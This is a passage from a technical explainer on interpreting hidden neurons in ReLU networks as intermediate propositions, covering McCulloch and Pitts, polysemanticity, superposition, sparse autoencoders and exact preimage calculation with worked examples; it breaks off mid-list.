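# Interpreting the intermediate steps of a multi-layer neural network when its hidden neurons have no direct meaning

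## What an intermediate proposition is, and why hidden neurons do not supply one

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of simple stages, called layers. The first list describes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's test results. The last list gives an answer, such as the digit in the photograph or a diagnosis. People who want to know why a network gave a particular answer would like to read the stages in between as steps of an argument, such as "the image has these strokes, so it has a loop at the bottom, so it is a 6." But the numbers in these stages come without a meaning. Researchers have to supply one, mostly by finding out which inputs produce a given pattern of these numbers and asking what those inputs share. A meaning they assign in this way is a *surrogate interpretation*.

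### The arithmetic of a layer

A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its *activation*. To compute it, the neuron multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a fixed number (a *weight*), adds up the products, adds one more constant (the *bias*), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

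a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The layers between input and output are called *hidden layers*, and their neurons are called hidden neurons. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, hidden layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

This arithmetic can be read as logic. Suppose two inputs stand for "the patient has a fever" and "the patient has a cough", each with the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A hidden neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 has a positive activation only when both statements are true, so it works as an "and". With a bias of 0, it works as an "or". A large negative weight works as an "unless". One layer is then a set of rules, where each neuron is active if certain statements are true of the input and certain others are not.

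The rules' conclusions have no names. Inputs and outputs have a *direct meaning*, which the task or the data fixes. Whoever assembled the records decided that the first number stands for fever, and the correct answers in the training data tie a given output to "is a 6". Training consists of running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the correct answers, and adjusting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The error depends only on the outputs, so it places no requirement on what a hidden neuron stands for. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* that researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly, down to the simple arithmetic of each neuron, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

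A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. A clinic runs two tests on every patient and wants to know whether the results disagree. Let A be 1 if the first test is positive and B be 1 if the second is. The following two networks each detect disagreement using two hidden neurons.

- The *difference network* has h₁ = ReLU(A − B) and h₂ = ReLU(B − A), with output h₁ + h₂.
- The *counting network* has g₁ = ReLU(A + B) and g₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), with output g₁ − 2g₂.

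| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks give the correct output for every patient, but their intermediate steps differ. In the difference network, the argument is that the tests disagree because only the first is positive or only the second is. In the counting network, the argument is that the tests disagree because at least one is positive and they are not both positive. Nobody could tell from the outputs which argument a given network implements.

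### McCulloch and Pitts: a neuron as a proposition

The idea that a neuron's activity amounts to a statement predates trained networks. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943, reprinted 1990), treated the response of any neuron as equivalent to a proposition which "proposed its adequate stimulus". They did not explain the phrase, but Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, takes it to mean the proposition that the neuron receives a certain input at a certain time. This is the oldest form of the surrogate idea, in which a response gets its meaning from whatever causes it.

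McCulloch and Pitts's neurons are all-or-none, meaning that each one either fires or does not at each tick of a common clock. A neuron fires if, one tick earlier, none of its inhibitory neighbours fired and enough of its excitatory neighbours did to exceed its threshold. McCulloch and Pitts wrote this condition as a logical formula. It has a "not" for each inhibitory neighbour, joined by "and" to an "or" with one clause for every set of excitatory neighbours that suffices. Each neighbour has a similar formula, so in a net without loops one can keep replacing neurons with their formulas until only the receptor neurons at the edge remain. Receptors have a direct meaning, such as "something cold is touching the skin", so every neuron behind them acquires a proposition about the world outside. Palm, in *Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts* (1986), summarises the scheme in the same way, with sensors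 verifying the elementary propositions and neurons further in representing logical combinations of them.

Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays produces only a feeling of cold. Write N₁ and N₂ for the firing of the heat and cold receptors, and N₃ and N₄ for the firing of neurons that go with the sensations of heat and cold. The requirements are:

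N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t−1), or N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2);

N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1).

To build the net, McCulloch and Pitts needed two more neurons, *a* and *b*, which the description of the illusion does not mention. Today these would be called hidden neurons. Substitution gives a proposition for each. Neuron *a* fires when the cold receptor fired one tick ago. Neuron *b* fires when the cold receptor fired two ticks ago and did not fire one tick ago, which means a cold touch has just ended.

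The label "the cold touch was brief" would be wrong for *b*, even though the net is meant to explain brief touches. The formula for *b* has no condition on how long the cold lasted, so *b* also fires at the end of a long cold touch. The heat neuron then fires one tick later, although McCulloch and Pitts say that a long cold touch feels only cold. Even in a net of six neurons, then, the natural description of a neuron can differ from its exact proposition, though here one line of algebra is enough to show the difference.

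The method worked because they started from a sentence and built a net to match it. Some engineers still work this way. Wang (2021), in *A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations*, builds networks from if-then rules. Each neuron stands for an object or event that the user has defined, so no neuron has an unclear meaning. But this method requires knowing the rules before building the network, and people train networks mostly for tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

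### What changes when the network is trained

Piccinini doubts that anyone today would accept the original theory's idealised neurons, or its assumption that single nerve impulses have propositional content. The theory describes artificial networks better than it describes brains. McCulloch and Pitts listed five physical assumptions, and a trained layered network satisfies several of them by design, because its layers compute in a fixed order and its structure does not change after training. They also assumed that one inhibitory impulse blocks a neuron completely, whereas a negative weight only lowers the neuron's total input, but they proved that, apart from timing, this difference does not affect what a net can express.

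The all-or-none assumption fails because a ReLU activation can be any number from zero upwards, so "the neuron is active" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a threshold. In the counting network, g₁ exceeds 0 for every patient with at least one positive test, but exceeds 1.5 only for patients with two. These thresholds give two different propositions for the same neuron. Neither captures everything the output receives from it, because g₁ − 2g₂ is zero for the last patient only if g₁ is 2 rather than 1.

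Exact substitution also becomes unreadable well before it becomes impossible. For a yes/no neuron that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on, McCulloch and Pitts's formula has 184,756 clauses, even when reduced to the smallest sets of inputs that make the neuron fire. "At least ten of the twenty" is a far better description, but somebody has to think of it. The next layer then takes neurons like this one as its premises.

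Two further conditions are that each neuron expresses one thing and that each thing has its own neuron. McCulloch and Pitts never had to state them, because someone who builds a network meets them automatically. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives a toy example of how both can fail. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. No single neuron stands for cat, and the inputs that activate neuron 1 include both cats and chairs.

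A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is *polysemantic*. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) recounts the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, though *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* lists other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. A polysemantic neuron still has an exact proposition, but that proposition joins unrelated conditions with "or", which makes it a poor premise. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that giving such a neuron a single description produces a vague one that misses the specific patterns that activate the neuron.

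Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they are much rarer than the field had believed. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that appears in both kinds of picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one direction, up or down, of a neuron's activation) have one main job, roughly 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026), he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can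 See Everything*, calls the work solid but warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as like-for-like figures. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

Nanda's objection matters especially if we want to read a network as an argument. A neuron with "one main job" may also have small offshoots, which are sets of inputs on which the neuron is active but the stated premise is false. Whether these inputs spoil the argument depends on how often they occur and what the later layers do with them, and a count of neurons with one main job measures neither.

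### From concepts to propositions

Labels for hidden neurons are often nouns, such as "dog", "Texas" or "legal text", which name concepts and so are neither true nor false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this matters with the concepts *kill* and *humans*. If both are active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". "Texas" could likewise belong to "the city is in Texas", "the speaker comes from Texas" or "the answer is not Texas". Nothing follows from "Texas" alone, but "the city is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" together imply that the capital of the city's state is Austin.

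An *intermediate proposition* is a statement, true or false of each input, that a hidden pattern can express. A *hidden pattern* is any condition on the activations of a hidden layer that the interpreter treats as one step, for instance a neuron being above a threshold or a particular combination of neurons being on and off. Reading a network as an argument about its input requires only such propositions. Chalmers also wants to know whether a system believes a proposition, aims at it or merely supposes it, and he proposes "thought logging", a running record of all such attitudes.

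Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Chalmers mentions the views that they are structures composed of concepts and that they are sets of possible worlds. The second view suits networks well if we replace possible worlds with possible inputs. The *input domain* is the set of inputs over which the interpretation is supposed to hold, and a proposition is the set of inputs in that domain of which it is true. For the clinic's four kinds of patient, "at least one test is positive" is the set {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}, and there are 16 propositions in all.

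The definition is useful because a hidden pattern also picks out a set of inputs. The inputs that produce the pattern are its *generating inputs*, and together they form its *preimage*. We can therefore compare a sentence with a pattern by comparing their sets, and the sentence interprets the pattern correctly when the sets coincide. Logic also works on these sets. "And" is the overlap of two sets, "not" is everything outside a set, and one proposition follows from another when its set contains the other's. In the counting network, removing the patients with two positive tests from those with at least one leaves exactly the patients whose tests disagree, so the argument is valid.

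A drawback of this definition is that sentences true of the same inputs count as the same proposition, so whether two sentences express the same proposition depends on the domain. If no patient in the clinic's records ever tested positive twice, "at least one positive" and "exactly one positive" pick out the same patients, and the records can't be used to tell the two apart.

The definition also makes it too easy to have a proposition. "This input is one of those that activate neuron 412" is always correct but useless. Listing the inputs is impractical, since there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. A surrogate interpretation must be a statement in words that a person already understands, and the set of inputs for which it is true must match the preimage closely enough for the purpose. This necessarily loses some detail. McCulloch and Pitts noticed that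 when a neuron has an "or" among its conditions, its firing may not determine which condition was met. They regarded this ignorance as the counterpart of the abstraction that makes knowledge useful.

### The order of the work

Someone who can run the counting network but cannot see its formulas can still interpret its hidden patterns. The interpreter first chooses a pattern, say g₁ above 0, and then looks for its generating inputs by trying all four kinds of patient. Three of them qualify, and all three have at least one positive test, so the pattern is labeled "at least one test is positive". The same steps give the other pattern, g₂ above 0, the label "both tests are positive".

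So far the labels rest only on what produces the patterns, and the network might not use the patterns at all. Chalmers separates two principles that theories of mental content rely on. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the other is that it represents what it helps bring about later. Neither is widely thought to be sufficient alone. The generating inputs are evidence for what a pattern represents under the first principle. To apply the second, the interpreter has to intervene by changing a hidden activation during a run and watching the output. For a patient with two positive tests, setting g₂ to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, which falsely indicates disagreement. This is what one would expect if g₂ carries the premise "both are positive" and the output depends on it.

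Last, the interpreter joins the steps, and may only then discover a bad choice made at the start. Suppose the first pattern had been g₁ above 1.5. Its correct label is "both tests are positive", the same as the label for g₂. Both labels would fit their generating inputs without exception, but no combination of them would yield the conclusion, because "not both positive" is also true of the patient with two negative tests.

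## Choosing the hidden pattern that counts as a step

The interpreter of the clinic's counting network had to set the threshold on the neuron g₁ = ReLU(A + B) at 0 rather than 1.5 for the steps to form a connected argument. Besides a threshold on one neuron, the hidden pattern could be a combination of neurons on and off, an activation within a range, or a high value along a *direction*, which is a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. The table gives one pattern of each kind, with g₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1) as the second neuron.

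| Kind of pattern | Example | Patients (A, B) who produce it | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron above a threshold | g₁ > 0 | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | At least one test is positive |
| Neurons on and off | g₁ on, g₂ off | (1,0), (0,1) | Exactly one test is positive |
| Range of one neuron | 0.5 < g₁ < 1.5 | (1,0), (0,1) | Exactly one test is positive |
| Direction | g₁ − 2g₂ > 0 | (1,0), (0,1) | Exactly one test is positive |

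The last three patterns pick out the patients whose tests disagree, which is the network's conclusion. Using one of them as a premise would therefore give the circular argument "the tests disagree, so the tests disagree". This happens partly because the network is so small, but it can happen in larger networks too. The more freedom a kind of pattern allows, the more of the network's remaining computation the interpreter can accidentally do while choosing one.

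### What speaks for each candidate

The simplest choice, and an old one, is a single neuron whose activation exceeds a threshold. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado reviewed 89 papers on turning networks into if-then rules. The earliest method dates from 1988. The methods they call decompositional write a rule for every hidden and output neuron, then chain the rules together. They rely on activations taking only a few distinct values after training, which ReLU does not guarantee.

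A pattern of on and off neurons can represent something that no single neuron does, such as a cat when neurons 1 and 2 are both on. Fixing which ReLUs are on also makes the layer linear, which helps with exact analysis. But 20 neurons have 1,048,576 on/off combinations, and most will match few inputs or none. In practice, the interpreter has to decide which neurons matter and leave most of them unspecified.

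A range suits a neuron whose moderate and high activations come from different kinds of input. However, a neuron in the next layer cannot test for a range using only one neuron, such as g₁. It multiplies g₁ by a weight, adds a bias and applies ReLU, so its activation can only rise with g₁ or only fall with it. The output of the counting network therefore needs g₂ as well, even though g₁ already contains the information that one test is positive.

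A direction gives each neuron in a layer a weight, and a single neuron is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. A ReLU neuron in the next layer becomes active when such a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold, which is a good reason to take directions seriously. But directions can fit arbitrary groupings of inputs too easily. In a layer of 768 neurons, barring coincidences among the activations, some direction will separate any 50 of 100 inputs from the other 50.

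### How close to the answer to look

In a network with many layers, the interpreter also has to choose which layer to examine, since patterns near the input tend to repeat the question and those near the output the conclusion.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's choice of "Austin" as the next token (a word or part of a word). They kept 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5. The three "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31, and one of them is described only as "words ending in 'un'". Neither group would add much to an argument about intermediate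 steps, because Dallas is already in the question and Austin is the answer. The "Texas" neurons, in layers 6 and 21, represent the step that neither the question nor the answer mentions. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

One way to tell a premise from a conclusion is to vary the question. A pattern that represents Texas should also appear for "Which state is Houston in?", but a "say Austin" pattern should not, because Austin is not the answer.

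Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, for small groups of neurons that work together across many texts (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). Groups that raise or lower the probability of a fixed word are concentrated in the last layers. Groups that complete a word from its first part peak at layer 0. Groups that handle retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, peak around layers 17 to 22. A language model assigned these categories, and the researchers warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad. Still, the upper-middle layers seem the best place to start looking for intermediate propositions in this model.

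A single proposition can span many layers. For example, the group that Arora and colleagues label "state" has members from layer 0 to layer 21.

### Why a neuron may be the wrong unit

Suppose a layer has no ReLU and holds two activations, v₁ for fever and v₂ for cough, each 0 or 1. The next neuron computes 2v₁ + v₂. The layer could just as well hold v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, provided the next neuron computes

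1.5(v₁ + v₂) + 0.5(v₁ − v₂) = 2v₁ + v₂.

The output is the same for every patient, but neither neuron now stands for fever. The first counts symptoms and the second compares them.

This works for any linear layer. Write **v** for its list of activations, W for the next layer's weights, and R for any matrix with an inverse, meaning any way of recombining the activations that R⁻¹ undoes. Replace **v** by R**v** (by multiplying the weights and biases that produce **v** by R) and replace W by WR⁻¹. Then

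(WR⁻¹)(R**v**) = W**v**,

so the network computes the same function as before. Nothing in its behaviour favours one set of axes over another, and the interpreter has no reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything.

ReLU removes most of this freedom, because recombining activations before a ReLU generally gives a different result from recombining them after it. For example, if two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, adding them before the ReLU gives ReLU(0) = 0, while adding them after it gives 1 + 0 = 1. The only changes that keep the network's output the same for all totals are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

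Reordering the neurons is harmless, but rescaling them matters for thresholds, because a threshold other than zero has meaning only relative to the neuron's scale. If we double the incoming weights of g₁ and halve its outgoing weight, the counting network behaves exactly as before. But g₁ is then 2 for a patient with one positive test, so "g₁ above 1.5" now means "at least one test is positive" instead of "both tests are positive".

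In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide has a region of weight settings where reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They also construct a region where the weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network computes it. Training need not end up in the first region.

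The theorem also concerns functions on all numerical inputs, so it cannot be used to distinguish the clinic's two networks by their answers for the four kinds of patient alone. The networks do differ on other inputs. When A = B = 0.5, for example, the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

There is evidence that the nonlinearity matters in practice. Each layer of Llama contains an MLP, a block that passes its neurons through a smooth relative of ReLU and then mixes their activations linearly into a set of outputs. Arora and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that suffice for a behaviour when all other units are held at their average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, whereas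 nothing singles out the axes of the outputs. Directions are therefore the natural candidates for steps in parts of a network without such a nonlinearity, where there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and attributes polysemantic neurons to the freedom to change axes. In its examples from ResNet50, an image classifier, one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear functions push meaning towards individual neurons without eliminating the polysemantic ones. Better axes would solve the problem if the freedom to change axes were its only cause, but not if there are more features than neurons, as in superposition.

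### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how superposition works. Take three features, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and give each one a direction in a layer of two neurons:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The directions point to the corners of a triangle. The layer has no ReLU of its own, and its activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Reading out a feature means multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, its own read-out is 1 and the other two are −1/2. That −1/2 is the *interference*, and a ReLU after the read-out removes it.

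| Features present, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Three read-outs | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −1/2 | 0.87 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −1/2 | −0.87 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 1/2 | 0.87 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, but when only one feature is present, the read-outs recover it perfectly. With two present, the read-outs identify the right two but give half their strength. With all three present, the features cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present. A weak feature can also go undetected when a strong one is present. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the second read-out is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

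Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rare. If the three features occur independently, the total loss happens once in eight inputs when each is present in half of all inputs, but only once in a million when each is present in 1%. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied this trade-off in small ReLU networks with sparse artificial features. According to *toy models of superposition reduced*, such networks learn triangles, among other arrangements.

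The example also shows how unreliable a single neuron's label can be here. In the table, "neuron 1 above 0" picks out the first feature quite well. But a layer without ReLU permits changes of axes, such as multiplying both activations by −1 and adjusting the read-outs so that their values stay the same. After this change, "neuron 1 above 0" means "the second or third feature is present". The three directions turn with the axes and still stand for one feature each.

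### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

We chose the directions in the triangle ourselves, but in a trained network nobody knows what they are or how many there are. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few learned directions at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied it to language models in 2023. The version below follows Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

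1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations **h** of one layer.
2. Compute a longer list, **z** = σ(W_enc **h** + b_enc). The function σ makes every entry zero or positive, and ReLU is one choice for it. In their main experiment on GPT-2, **z** has 16,384 entries.
3. Rebuild the activations as **ĥ** = W_dec **z** + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each entry of **z** is the amount of that direction to add.
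4. Adjust the weights and biases to reduce the loss ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total of the entries of **z**, and the number α sets how much this counts.

The SAE produces a dictionary of directions, called features, and, for each input, a short list of the active features and their strengths. The interpreter can then treat "feature 5,210 is active" as a hidden pattern. The SAE doesn't describe what the feature means, so someone still has to study the inputs that activate it.

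The penalty makes the directions informative. In the triangle, an SAE could rebuild every pair of activations perfectly with the four directions left, right, up and down. Rebuilding the second feature would then take 1/2 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. With d₂ in the dictionary, it takes a total of only 1. Reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish these dictionaries, but the penalty is lower for the triangle's directions.

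The penalty only works if the columns of W_dec have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the entries of **z** smaller, without making **z** any sparser. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + αz, which is smallest at z = 1 − α/2 instead of z = 1. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of **z**, and sets the rest to zero.

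### Do the same features come back?

An SAE starts training from random weights. If its features were the network's own steps, a second SAE with different starting weights should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so any one run probably misses features that a person would find meaningful.

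*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the random start. Paulo and Belrose point out that previous studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and ReLU rather than TopK, and both choices increased the overlap in their own tests. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) fits this explanation, since its dictionary had just 15 features and an average of 93.3% matched across five runs.

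Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Removing unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

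Taken together, the unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. To see how this could arise, the researchers made artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. This is the change-of-axes problem on a smaller scale. Many sets of directions within the plane work about equally well, and each SAE learns a different one. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does explain them, the interpreter would do better to treat the plane as the unit than to label the directions that one SAE happened to learn.

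They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few features were stable across training runs, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found a learned step. Repeating the SAE training takes little effort and should be a routine check.

Stability alone doesn't justify choosing a unit. ReLU with the sparsity penalty gave 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it accounted for only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. The network's own neurons are trivially stable, because they are the same in every analysis.

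### Neurons and groups of neurons as rivals

Evidence from 2026 suggests that SAE features are no better than neurons as steps. Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy. SAEs also leave a reconstruction error, which adds a part to the explanation that nobody can interpret, while using neurons directly avoids this error. This comparison covers only one grammatical skill, though, and neurons might do worse on others.

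Researchers can divide a single neuron that is too broad. *NeuronScope* found that texts activating one Llama neuron fall into several separate clusters. In the language model Gemma, *DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into 19 narrower subunits. The whole neuron responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages.

Another remedy is to look at several neurons together. Shilov and colleagues recorded which neurons mattered most for the next token in ten million texts, linked neurons that often mattered together, and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. One group has six neurons, in six layers between 2 and 14, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Switching off the group changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average. Those six layers have 86,016 neurons in total. Switching off all of them except the group and four neurons that rank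 among the most important for more than 20% of texts changed the probability by only 0.08.

Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, while removing several did real damage, a result the researchers call redundant voting. So "all six neurons are on" is the wrong pattern for this step. A better one would be "enough of these neurons are on", or a weighted sum, since their contributions are unequal. That makes the group closer to a direction than to an on/off combination, except that its neurons are in different layers.

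Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The method found no such group for most predictions. It may have missed some groups because it considers only the last position in the text and depends on how often a behaviour occurs in the data.

### Reading a step from the weights as a code

All these methods start from activations, but *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes starting from the weights. In their account, each feature has a *code*, a set of neurons that each compute the feature. Codes share neurons, which is why the neurons are polysemantic.

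A small version has six yes/no inputs and three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 form the code for "x₁ and x₂", neurons 2 and 3 the code for "x₃ and x₄", and neurons 1 and 3 the code for "x₅ and x₆":

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₆ − 1)

n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

n₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ − 1)

If only x₁ and x₂ are true, neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is not, so exactly one code is complete. If only x₁ and x₃ are true, neuron 2 is active by accident, but no code is complete and the network can filter it out. If x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all true, the scheme fails because all three neurons are active and all three codes are complete, although none of the conjunctions holds. As with the triangle, sharing works only while few inputs are true at once. Using three neurons for three conjunctions saves no neurons, but 100 neurons contain 4,950 pairs, so larger layers have room for many more codes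 than neurons, but with more interference.

The natural hidden pattern here is a set of neurons that are all on. This pattern is also roughly a direction, because codes with little overlap produce activations that are nearly at right angles, so an SAE might find the same step. The SAE would show when the feature is active, but the weights also show why. In this example, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs with positive weights to both neuron 1 and neuron 2, and the bias of −1 makes the rule an "and".

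Adler and colleagues found such codes far more often than chance would produce them in small networks that had learned logical formulas by ordinary training. For some of these networks, they recovered the whole computation from the weights alone. They also found that accuracy broke down once the formulas became too large for the codes to fit. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and yes/no inputs, and they describe their work on more complex networks as preliminary.

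## Working back exactly from a hidden pattern to the inputs

For the clinic's networks, the interpreter could find the inputs that produce a pattern by trying all four kinds of patient. An input made of continuous measurements or pixels has far too many possible values to try them all. But ReLU is simple enough that we can use algebra to work backwards from a condition on hidden activations to conditions on the input. The result is the pattern's preimage, which is the set of all inputs that produce it, including inputs nobody has recorded.

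Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) worked back exactly from on/off patterns to inputs in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Their *decision pattern* requires some neurons to be on (activation above 0) and others to be off (activation exactly 0), and places no condition on the rest. Its *support* is the number, or share, of inputs in the data that match the pattern.

### A preimage worked out in full

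Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. All the biases are zero.

v₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

v₂₁ = ReLU(0.5v₁₁ − 0.2v₁₂) and v₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5v₁₁ + 0.1v₁₂)

y₁ = v₂₁ − v₂₂ and y₂ = v₂₂ − v₂₁

The network's answer is class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂. For the input (1, −1), the first layer holds 2 and 0, the second holds 1 and 0, and the outputs are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, so the answer is class 1.

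Suppose we want the preimage of "v₂₁ on, v₂₂ off", and the input domain is the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1. v₂₁ is on when 0.5v₁₁ > 0.2v₁₂, which simplifies to v₁₁ > 0.4v₁₂, and v₂₂ is off when v₁₁ ≥ 0.2v₁₂. Since v₁₂ is never negative, the first condition implies the second, so we only need v₁₁ > 0.4v₁₂.

This is still a condition on hidden neurons. To turn it into a condition on the inputs, we have to remove the two ReLUs in the first layer. Each of the two first-layer neurons is either on and equal to its total, or off and equal to zero, so there are four cases.

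| v₁₁ | v₁₂ | Inputs in this case | v₁₁ > 0.4v₁₂ becomes | Part of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ > 0, always true here | All of it |
| On | On | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ > 0.4(x₁ + x₂) | Where 3x₁ > 7x₂ |
| Off | On | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 0 > 0.4(x₁ + x₂), never true here | None |
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 > 0, never true | None |

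When both neurons are on, the inequality simplifies to 0.6x₁ > 1.4x₂ and then to 3x₁ > 7x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, this already implies x₁ > x₂, so we can drop the latter. The preimage therefore has two pieces:

- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂
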